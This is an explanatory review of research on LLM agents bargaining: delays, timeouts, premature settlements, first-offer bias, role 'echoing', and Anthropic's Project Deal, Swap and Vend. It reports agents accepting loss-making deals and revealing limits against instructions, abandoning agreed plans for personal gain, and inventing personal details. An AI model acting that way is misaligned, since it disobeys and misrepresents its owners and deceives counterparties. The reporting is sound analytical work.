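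The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs after every offer. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts in the first round. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, while a buyer with low demand refuses and makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in the second round. This refusal causes the only delay in the benchmark, and it shows the seller that demand is low. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

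The agents took 2.98 rounds on average. Only 24 of the 2,160 haggles reached the cap, so the deal rate was 98.9%. Before any adjustment for delay, the agents captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain.

To measure the loss from the extra rounds, the researchers multiplied each side's gain by its discount factor once for every round after the first. Both agents' prompts listed these factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. At 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first round, and at 0.4 it is worth 16%. After this adjustment, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible gain, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark, even though the deal rates differed by only about one percentage point.

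| Models | Deal rate | Rounds | Gain before delay | Gain after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Rational benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The flagship models agreed on better contracts than the baseline models but took longer, and the delay cancelled their advantage. Speed varied widely within each tier. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, finished in 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3% of the gain after delay, more than any other model. Qwen3-Max, a flagship, took 3.75 rounds and kept 50.8%.

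A high deal rate can also hide bad deals. In 19.2% of their haggles, the baseline models agreed to a contract with an expected loss for one side, despite instructions to reject such contracts. The flagship models never did. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study that don't reason before they answer, made nearly all of these deals. A program that checks each contract for an expected loss before it becomes binding would catch these deals.

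In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, model capability, patience, buyer type and who moved first together explain only 7% of the variation in captured gains. Capability accounts for 66% of that 7%. The calculation leaves out the loss-making deals, where capability made the largest difference.

A company would not lose the missing 34% in practice, because a round between two agents takes seconds. The researchers describe the discounting as a stress test. A round could take days if a person had to approve every offer, and the delay would then matter more.

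The agents responded to the stated discounting, but less than the benchmark predicts. They took 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9 and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. Haggling took longer when the researchers removed discounting from the prompts. In the benchmark, a buyer with a factor of 0.4 facing a seller with 0.9 gets about 13% of the gain, but the buyers' agents got 40%.

The cause of the extra rounds is only partly clear. When the seller's agent opened, it proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels of demand. That quantity suits neither type of buyer, so more haggling follows. But when the buyer's agent opened, it usually proposed a quantity that matched its demand, and those haggles lasted about as long (2.97 rounds against 2.99). The agents presumably spent much of that time haggling over the payment.

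Some of the delay benefited one owner. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, haggles lasted 2.46 rounds and earned the seller $931 on average. With the roles reversed, they lasted 2.03 rounds and earned the seller $680. Holding out is therefore not always a malfunction, even if it reduces the joint gain once the loss from delay is counted. Other rounds were avoidable. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer before each message shortened the haggles, with no clear change in the joint gain before that loss or in how the two sides divided it.

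Greater capability also didn't guarantee a larger share of the gain against another company's model. When Qwen3-Max sold to the other two flagships, it kept only 27%.

### Timeouts within a few dollars of a deal

*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) gave five models 111 buying and selling tasks that ranged from selling a used phone worth a few hundred dollars to selling a business worth up to $120,000. Some tasks had one buyer and one seller, and others had several of each. The same model played every part, and the harness stopped each haggle after 20 rounds. Each agent had to name exactly one price per turn, and a deal required both sides to name the same price.

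| Model | Haggles that timed out | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.7% | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 15.0 |

The three models without timeouts came out in November and December 2025. The two that timed out are much smaller, and one of them, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, dates from July 2024. With no timeouts in 111 tasks, a true timeout rate of up to about 2.7% is still plausible. The flagship models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also haggled with copies of themselves 720 times and with each other 1,440 times, and always agreed within ten rounds. Developers have since released stronger models, so timeouts in short haggles where a deal is possible are now mainly a problem with small or old models.

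Neither experiment tested whether strong models refuse when they should. In the supply-chain game, a profitable contract always exists. In the tasks that Liu and her co-authors designed, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 closed every deal without naming a price outside their limits, so every task must have had a workable price. Their 100% deal rate therefore doesn't show how they would handle a budget below the seller's cost, which was the hardest condition for the older buyers.

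The smaller models often came very close to agreement but still failed to reach it. Of Qwen3-14B's 23 timeouts, 10 came within $5 of a deal at some point, as did 25 of Llama-3.1-8B's 54. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models can find the right price range but can't make the last small concession. The failures occurred in all types of task, which also suggests that the cause was the models rather than the complexity of the market. However, each model attempted each task only once.

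Two copies of Qwen3-14B haggling over a software subscription spent most of their rounds on the last $50. The buyer's agent opened at $8,000 and the seller's agent at $9,600. By the third round they were at $8,700 and $8,750, but they took five more rounds to close the gap. Towards the end, the buyer's agent repeated its offer of $8,700 in almost the same words, while the seller's agent came down from $8,702.50 to $8,701 and then to $8,700. The buyer's agent said that $8,701 was slightly over budget, although it had earlier said that it wanted to finalize within $9,000. It also kept adding the required closing phrase, "MAKE DEAL", which couldn't close a sale while the two prices differed.

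GPT-5.2 haggled over small amounts too. When its two agents haggled over a jacket, they were at $130 and $135 after two rounds, moved to $132 and $134, and then agreed on $133. The gap closed quickly because both agents moved in each round, whereas in the subscription haggle the seller's agent made the final concessions alone and in tiny steps.

This experiment penalizes delay much less than the supply-chain study does. A deal loses 1% of its score for each round after the first, so a third-round deal keeps 98%. The same transcript could therefore look efficient in one study and wasteful in the other. Round counts are easier to compare between the studies than discounted gains, although a round of talks over quantity and payment involves more than a round over a single price.

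### How the round cap affects the results

Each experiment ends a negotiation at its round cap and counts it as a deadlock if there is no deal by then, so deadlock rates from experiments with caps of 10, 20 and 30 rounds aren't directly comparable. For example, if the averages count each timeout as 20 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's successful haggles took about 10.3 rounds on average, and a cap of 10 would have turned many of them into timeouts.

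By the same calculation, Qwen3-14B's successful haggles took about 4.6 rounds, roughly as many as Gemini 3 Flash needed. Its haggles seem to have either closed quickly or got stuck. A higher cap might have allowed some of those within a few dollars of a deal to close, but it would only have added messages to those in a true loop. Running the same haggles under two different caps would help to distinguish the ones that were progressing slowly from the ones that weren't progressing at all.

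Agents that know about the cap on rounds can treat it as a deadline. Agents in the supply-chain study and in Liu and colleagues' study were told how many rounds they had, but those in Zhu and colleagues' study were not. An open market may have no announced last round, so agents may not behave there as they do under a known deadline.

The experiments also differed in how an agent could end a haggle. In the experiment with consumer products, the buyer's agent could end the exchange by refusing. In the other two, neither agent could leave without a deal, so even a sensible refusal would have ended as a timeout. Giving both agents an explicit way to refuse would distinguish sensible refusals from failures to stop.

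All three harnesses stopped the exchange once they registered a deal, so they couldn't record agents that go on thanking each other and confirming the sale. They also couldn't measure how long a loop would last if nothing interrupted it, so a deadlock at round 30 shows only that the haggle would have lasted at least 30 rounds. A harness that detected repeated offers could have stopped many of these haggles earlier, but it would also have to avoid cutting off an agent that was about to concede the last dollar.

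## Simulations in which agents agree too easily

Agents also fail by settling too soon. In simulations, some pairs divide resources equally when an unequal division would give both owners more. Some buyers' agents accept the first offer they receive, and some agents give away most of their owner's gain without being pressed. These agents often settle without comparing the deal with what they would get by refusing it. A quick deal can be sound when both sides have made that comparison, as in Rubinstein's model.

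### Equal shares for unequal needs

The total gain is fixed in a haggle over a single price, but it can change when there are several goods to divide, because each side may need different ones. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) uses a game of this second kind. Two agents share a pool of resources such as wood, stone and gold, and each has a private list of projects. A project turns a set mix of resources into points, for example 3 wood and 2 stone into 50 points. In each round, each agent may send up to five messages, and then both submit their purchases at the same time. If together they ask for more of any resource than the pool contains, neither scores anything.

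Suppose the pool holds 8 wood and 8 stone. One agent's project needs 3 wood and 1 stone, the other's needs 1 wood and 3 stone, and an agent earns 50 points each time it completes its project. If both agents take 4 wood and 4 stone, each can complete its project once, for a total of 100 points, and half the pool goes unused. If one takes 6 wood and 2 stone and the other takes 2 wood and 6 stone, each can complete its project twice, for a total of 200 points. Both do better with unequal shares, but they can discover this only by telling each other what their projects need.

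The researchers ran 720 four-round games with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, in every pairing. They kept only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it saw both sides' projects, so a poor result suggests a problem with the interaction rather than the arithmetic. Where the two sides' goals conflicted most, agents captured 63.2% of the best possible joint score when they could exchange messages, compared with 18.0% when they couldn't.

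In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource, and 48.8% of those rounds fell short of the best joint score. Yao and colleagues call these suboptimal equal splits "perfunctory fairness". An equal split sounds acceptable and lets the agents avoid asking which resources the other side could do without. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally most often, in 15.9% of rounds, followed by Qwen 3.5 Flash at 12.7% and GPT-5 mini at 10.7%.

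The 48.8% is weaker evidence against equal splits than it seems. Agents missed the best joint score in about 48% of all rounds, averaged over the six pairings and three levels of conflict, so equal splits did about as well as everything else. That average includes the 15.7% of rounds in which the agents asked for too much and scored nothing. Without those, about 38% of the remaining rounds fell short. If equal splits rarely exceeded the supply, they would then be somewhat worse than other purchases that went through. Equal amounts of one resource can also be part of the best plan.

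Showing both agents each other's projects removed most of the wasteful equal splits. In games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, these splits fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%, and the agents captured 85.3% of the possible score instead of 79.6%. Yet the share of rounds with the best joint score didn't improve (50.0% against 52.9%). One reason may be that the agents now settled on an early plan and kept it. When their purchases went through but fell short of the best score, they repeated them in the next round 46.7% of the time, up from 23.1%.

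Some agents agreed easily on quantities in conversation and then submitted different ones. A language model that labelled the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the rounds where agents exceeded the supply. In one recurring pattern, an agent proposed a plan, the other accepted, and the first then switched to purchases that earned it more.

Pairs of agents running on different models often did better than pairs running on the same model. At the highest level of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini captured 79.8% of the possible score, compared with 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini and 63.7% for two copies of Claude. The advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible. With fully compatible goals, GPT-5 mini did worse with Qwen 3.5 Flash (87.4%) than with a copy of itself (94.0%).

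Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, set a simpler task in which an even split always gives both agents fewer points than they could get. Two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other does the reverse. An even split gives each agent 150 points, or 300 in total. If each takes all of the good it prefers, each gets 200 points, or 400 in total.

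Pairs of two small Llama models from Meta talked freely and reached deals that averaged 75% and 76% of the maximum. An even split would give 75%. The deals varied somewhat, and one agent that Albayaydh and Zhao quote settled for 57 units of one good and 43 of the other. But these pairs found very little of the gain that trading could have given both agents.

### The first offer usually wins

An agent choosing among several sellers can settle too soon, without waiting for the other offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study agents on both sides of a sale. An assistant agent shops for each customer, and a service agent represents each business, either a restaurant or a building contractor. The assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives priced offers and pays for one.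 The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

When several offers arrived, the assistants paid for the first one in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time, never waiting to compare. GPT-4.1 was the most open to later offers when it hired contractors, but it still chose the first in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, although in GPT-4.1's case it was only 4.5-fold.

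A business's place in the search results mattered much less. When the researchers listed three identical businesses in different orders, the stronger models chose each position about equally often. The bias therefore depends on when an offer arrives, which a business can control by answering faster.

Even a 4.5-fold advantage is large enough to change what businesses spend money on. Suppose a contractor makes a profit of $100 on each job. With customers who use GPT-4.1, the contractor earns an average of $60 per enquiry by replying first and $13.30 by replying third. To earn as much when replying third, the contractor would need a profit of about $450 per job. Faster replies are then a better investment than lower prices or better work, because an agent that has already paid will never see a better offer that arrives later.

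How much the customer loses by accepting the first offer depends on what it contains. In the simulation, a purchase is worth twice the average price of the items, but only if the business provides every item and amenity the customer requested. Someone who wants an $11 plate of flautas with outdoor seating and live music gains $11 by buying it at a suitable restaurant for the average price. If the restaurant has no live music, the customer loses the full $11. But if the competing offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first, so a 100% rate of first-offer acceptance shows that agents fail to compare offers but doesn't necessarily mean that customers are worse off.

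With three well-matched businesses to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the researchers lengthened the list of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains dropped by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists include more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive first. Confusion over a longer list could also cause the drop, and most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

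Yao and colleagues found a weaker form of the same pattern. In 12.9% of rounds, one agent told the other exactly what to take, usually in the first message, before either knew what the other needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of these proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%. In the opening rounds, accepted proposals led to a poor joint result about 40% of the time.

Even when agents do haggle, the opening price can determine the final price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered to its owner. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price either agent proposed and only weakly on how much either owner cared about price. This rewards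 a bold opening offer, as splitting the difference does. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues gave buyers' agents large budgets, the agents accepted the first price below the budget.

### Sellers that give the whole range away

An agent can also haggle for several rounds and still give up everything. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people on the same house sale. Both sides know the asking price of $240,000 and what similar houses nearby sold for. The seller's private minimum is $225,000 and the buyer's private maximum is $235,000, so the middle of the bargaining range is $230,000. The human results came from an earlier experiment. Four small OpenAI models each haggled 100 times with a copy of itself, both in free conversation and with numbers only.

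| Negotiators | Median price, conversation | Median price, numbers only | Seller's share of the range at the conversation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0% |

The median price of $225,000 means that at least half the deals left the seller with no gain. Shah and colleagues write that GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini drift to this price in either role. But when a model haggles with its own copy, a single price is the result for both roles. The buyer copy gained what the seller copy gave up, so the result doesn't show that these models are generous in general.

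The prompts may account for part of the drift. Shah and colleagues published buyer prompts for several variants of the sale, and these set a target price of $225,000, the seller's minimum, so a buyer's agent that opens at $225,000 is following its instructions. The target doesn't explain why a seller's agent with an asking price of $240,000 accepted its minimum. The researchers found that the sellers' agents on three of the models often revealed their minimum early, against instructions, and the buyer's agent then only had to repeat the figure.

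In six variants of the sale, the researchers gave one or both sides better or worse alternatives and more or less time pressure. The final price depended more on the model than on who had the stronger position. When the prompts described the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price stayed at $225,000. GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000, the top of the range, in most variants, even when the seller was under pressure and the buyer wasn't. An agent that always settles at one end of the range responds to the owners' circumstances no better than one that always splits the difference.

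The house sale is also evidence that splitting the difference isn't peculiar to machines. People ended in the middle, while these agents mostly didn't, and people who haggle on eBay often split the difference too. But the human median doesn't show how people got there. They took 5.6 turns on average and may have learned something about each other's limits along the way. If they did, choosing a fair price with that knowledge is different from halving the gap between arbitrary opening offers, as two agents might.

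Stronger models don't all split the gain evenly either. When models haggled with copies of themselves in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Only Google's models came close to an even split, although the pooled average was 53.5%.

A simulation's rules can force midpoint prices. The agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) play a repeated version of the sealed-offer game from bargaining theory, so the rules set every sale price halfway between the two offers. These prices therefore can't be used to tell whether the agents prefer to meet in the middle.

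### When the buyer's agent takes the seller's part

Some agents concede because they lose track of whom they represent. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) use the title term for a failure in which an agent drops its assigned role and mirrors its partner. They paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with 3 versions of the seller's agent, for 66 configurations, and collected over 2,500 conversations, most of them about hotel bookings, car sales or industrial supplies. GPT-4o then marked any completed conversation in which an agent's words or decisions fitted the other side's role.

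Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% across models, and it was usually the customer's agent that echoed. Across the three types of sale, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates ranged from 64% to 73%, while GPT-5's ranged from 2% to 10%. GPT-4o's ranged from 17% for industrial supplies to 58% for cars. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and longer reasoning didn't reduce echoing further. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer didn't eliminate echoing, but making agents state their role in every reply reduced it sharply.

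The exact rates of echoing depend on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human reviewers on 91.1% of 150 conversations. But on another sample, GPT-4o labeled 28.0% of conversations as echoing, while GPT-4.1 labeled 46.2%.

In one hotel booking, the hotel's agent offers to add late checkout for $20, which brings the price to $160 a night. The customer's agent replies as if it worked at the hotel, saying it has saved the offer "for you", confirming the room at $160 and asking whether it can help with anything else. The hotel's agent then makes the booking. Under the published prompt for this task, the customer has a budget of $150, loses one point for each dollar of the price and gains 3 points for late checkout. Accepting the $20 offer therefore lowered the customer's score by 17 points.

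Haggling depends on each agent checking offers against its own owner's interests. When the customer's agent adopts the seller's role, no one checks them for the customer. In its next message, that agent presents the seller's latest terms as settled or proposes new terms in the seller's name. The seller's agent has no reason to object to a price it has just asked for, so the two agree without bargaining over the price.

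The same confusion can cost the seller instead. In one car sale, the dealer's agent asks $35,500 for a Toyota RAV4 and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer's agent replies as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's agent agrees at once. The customer saves $1,000 because their agent made a concession on the dealer's behalf and the dealer's agent accepted it. Neither agent defended its own owner's position, although only the dealer lost money.

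Many cases of echoing may harm neither owner. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that lasted 9.6 turns on average, so agents often lost their roles near the end. In another hotel booking, the customer's agent secured a room for $140 and the hotel's agent confirmed it. The customer's agent then congratulated the hotel's agent on its reservation and said it looked forward to welcoming it. The 70% figure is a rate of lost roles, not of bad deals. An owner would also struggle to notice either problem from completion rates, since about 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed transaction.

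### Evidence on concession spirals

Few experiments test directly for concession spirals, and they provide better evidence of one-sided collapse than of mutual escalation. The most detailed measurements come from Cosentino and colleagues, who studied a car sale with ten terms, mainly using Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on both sides.

The researchers scored each new offer on how much the agent conceded and how much it gained. They measured concession by adding up the changes in the direction the agent thought the other side wanted, across every term it had considered from the other side's point of view. They measured gain by averaging the changes on the terms that mattered most to the agent's owner, counting improvements as positive and losses as negative. A good trade scores above zero on both, for example when a seller raises the price and includes a warranty that costs it little.

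The agents rarely made such trades. When they conceded, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. Sellers' agents tended to move towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers' agents tended to move away from what they believed the seller wanted. The same model played both parts, so the difference came from the role. A spiral needs both sides to accommodate each other, and the buyers' agents tended not to.

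Sellers got little in return for their concessions. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its preference in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the car model or interior got almost the same price as those that didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000. When the seller's agent was told what the buyer cared about, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is the ideal deal. The seller's score fell by 0.044, which is small enough to be chance, but the extra information clearly didn't help the seller.

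A small model in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) also often conceded too much once the other side resisted its first proposal. Training it to imitate example negotiations raised over-concession to 29.4%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made its concessions more selective.

The closest thing to a direct test of mutual concession is *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), which covers 750 trials that ended in agreement and 330 that broke down. An agent acknowledged a constructive signal from the other at least once in 49.5% of the agreements and 19.7% of the breakdowns. Conflict escalated in every breakdown but in only 2.7% of the agreements. Breakdowns usually lasted longer, which gave any pattern more chances to appear, so the comparison probably exaggerates the link with conflict and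 understates the link with reciprocity. The counts show that agents return goodwill, but they don't measure whether the concessions grew.

In a transcript from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), the concessions shrink as two agents, Red and Blue, negotiate how to divide $100. Blue lowers its demand from $85 to $75. Red, whose owner had told it to concede gradually, raises its offer from $5 to $10 and asks for a larger reduction. If each agent kept conceding half as much as the other just had, they would concede only another $5 between them and deadlock $60 apart.

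Some buyers' agents take back concessions. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which tested GPT and Gemini models, describes "reversed concessions" in which a buyer's offers move away from a settlement, whereas people's offers generally move towards one. A reversal can slow a spiral, but it leaves the seller unsure what the buyer is willing to pay.

The rules of an experiment can hide such reversals or make steady concessions more likely. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models haggle with simulated opponents whose behaviour the researchers controlled. Its protocol forbids an agent to withdraw a concession, so the agent's offers can only stay where they are or move towards the opponent's. Some opponents react strongly to the agent's latest moves and others hardly at all, so the researchers can isolate how an agent responds to concessions.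 However, this setup can't show how two language models would affect each other.

A direct test would have two models haggle without that restriction and record the size of every concession. If the product of their gains stayed above 1 across exchanges, the pair would be in a spiral, even if they stopped at a reasonable price.

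## Markets with real goods and agents left running

In two markets Anthropic ran for its staff, agents haggled over belongings that people then exchanged in person. Both markets mostly worked. The best-documented cases of runaway messaging come from agents left running together for hours or days, usually with no sale to close.

### A classified market with no set rules

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025 and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped each agent's prompt. For a week, the agents posted listings, made bids and closed deals on the company's Slack. They couldn't consult their owners, and nobody could intervene.

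The office market had no fixed protocol. A program picked agents at random, and the chosen agent could list an item, bid on someone else's or close a deal. In most simulations with one buyer and one seller, an agent can only answer the other side, but an agent in this market could leave a message unanswered and bid on something else. That gave it a reason not to use its turns haggling over the last dollar.

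Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants met afterwards to exchange goods, but only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings stayed close to 4.

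The agents listed more than 500 items, so roughly two thirds went unsold. Stalled haggling or a lack of interest could explain some of these. Anthropic reported the number of completed deals but not the number of failed haggles or messages, so we can't tell how often agents deadlocked. The fairness ratings are weak evidence about prices, because owners saw what they got but not what the other side would have accepted.

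### The folding bike and the dog

The two agents settled on a price for the folding bike in five messages. The buyer's agent, whose owner had told it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, advertised for any kind of bike and said it had up to $100. The seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some repair for around $75. The buyer's agent replied that $75 would be fair for a bike in good shape, mentioned the tyres and the latch, and suggested that they "meet in the middle at $55". It had made no earlier bid, and $55 is the midpoint between $75 and $35. The seller's agent proposed to "split the difference" at $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

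The two agents exchanged some information about the bike's value by discussing its condition. But nothing they said about the repairs explains the $65, which is halfway between $75 and $55.

In one of the mixed markets, an agent running on Haiku sold the same bike for the same owner to the same buyer for $38. The price fell by $27 even though the owners' instructions hadn't changed. Much of such a gap can come from the opening price. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Anthropic picked these single examples to illustrate a wider difference, so they don't establish what usually happens.

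The buyer's agent for the bike published its maximum before anyone made an offer. Another buyer's agent, bidding $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, volunteered that it could spend up to $5. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, sellers' agents raised their prices to match the budgets that buyers' agents revealed. The bike's seller instead asked for $25 less than the buyer's stated limit, but a less friendly seller could have used the same information to ask for $100.

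In the longest exchange that Anthropic describes, one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent accepted after what Anthropic calls a "surprisingly protracted discussion". At one point, an agent apologized for its slow reply and invented details about its life, saying it had been busy since moving into a new home and mentioning a chair that started conversations. The agents still agreed on a visit, and the two employees and the dog went through with it.

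This resembles runaway messaging, because the visit was free from the start and no message could improve the price. Some of the discussion may still have been useful, since a dog visit needs a day and a place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online. If so, the agent copied a busy person's apology but had no other commitments to keep the conversation short. Invented details could do more damage in a sale, such as a repair history that a seller's agent made up for the bike.

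### A better model against a tougher brief

Anthropic used the parallel markets to estimate how much a person gained from a stronger model and how much from telling the agent to bargain hard. Claude read the interviews and judged which owners had asked for aggressive tactics. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect.

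| Change | Effect on the sale price | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent runs on Opus, not Haiku | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Buyer's agent runs on Opus, not Haiku | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Seller asks for aggressive tactics | About $1 higher, after allowing for the asking price | 0.275 |
| Buyer asks for aggressive tactics | $0.56 higher | 0.778 |

The median item sold for $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is large. The first two estimates compare the same items across markets, but they may overstate the effect because Opus agents might also have been better at finding promising deals. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals each than people with a Haiku agent.

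Comparing average prices across pairings exaggerates the stronger model's advantage. Items sold for $24.18 on average when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, and for $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 that a buyer saved on the same item by having the stronger model. Much of the remaining $3.10 probably reflects differences in the items traded.

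Owners didn't notice that a weaker model had cost them money. On average, they rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Owners who can't detect a $27 difference on a bike are unlikely to notice that an agent conceded too early.

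Sellers who asked their agents to sound tough got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounted for nearly all of the difference. The first price also strongly influenced the final price in the simulated car sales.

The evidence that instructions don't affect prices is weaker than the evidence that the choice of model does. An estimate of $0.56 with a p-value of 0.778 has a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so the experiment could have missed a saving of about $3 per item from aggressive buying, which is more than a stronger model saved. The agents clearly followed other instructions, including the one to talk like a cowboy, which changed the wording of every message but still led to an ordinary compromise at $65.

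### Swapping books

Project Swap, a more controlled sequel that Anthropic published in September 2026, tested how well agents knew what their owners wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste in reading. Their agents then pitched and haggled on a trading floor to get each person a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's.

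The agents ranked 61% of book pairs in the same order as their owners did. Ten books form 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for one that guessed at random. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. In the other 39% of pairs, the agent would prefer the book its owner liked less. Most of these mistakes may involve books that the owner liked about equally, in which case they would do little harm.

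Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their owners. If two agents each misjudge their owner's taste, they can quickly agree to a swap that both consider an improvement but that leaves both owners worse off. Haggling longer wouldn't help, because neither agent would learn more about its own owner. In a milder case from Project Deal, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

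Afterwards, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did. These repeated runs are stronger evidence than a single run, where one lucky early trade can change what is left for everyone else.

Both markets give a favourable picture of how agents trade. The participants worked for the same company, volunteered and would meet the people they traded with. One told Claude it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Anthropic says it didn't make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial, and every agent in it ran on a Claude model. The average price was about $20, so an agent that gave away the whole bargaining range cost its owner a few dollars. Neither market shows what happens when thousands of dollars are at stake, or when a company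 has tuned its agent to exploit strangers who accept the first offer.

### A manager and a shopkeeper through the night

Agents that share a channel can keep talking even when neither is trying to win anything from the other. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop that an agent called Claudius ran with the company Andon Labs. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because it gave customers too many discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on requests to treat customers leniently. The two agents discussed strategy in their own Slack channel.

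Staff sometimes woke to find that Cash and Claudius had chatted all night and drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". In the sample Anthropic published, Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement" and Claudius answers with an "ultimate final confirmation". Both agents kept declaring the conversation finished, but each declaration gave the other agent something to acknowledge. The buyer's and seller's agents that thank each other after selling a lamp are in the same position, except that they have a completed sale to confirm.

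The overnight chats are documented, but their extent is unknown. Anthropic published two messages and gave no number of nights, messages or tokens. The only duration, 12 hours and 47 minutes, comes from a message in which Cash also claimed an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents" for a shop run from an office fridge, so the figure is unreliable.

Earlier AI conversations with no task had drifted in a similar direction. Nautilus' *This Is What Happens When AI Talks to Itself* describes how Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The exchanges ended in bliss, Sanskrit and emojis. Claudius and Cash drifted despite having a shop to run and a revenue target, so a commercial goal in the prompt isn't enough to prevent this. Both ran on the same underlying model, which may have contributed.

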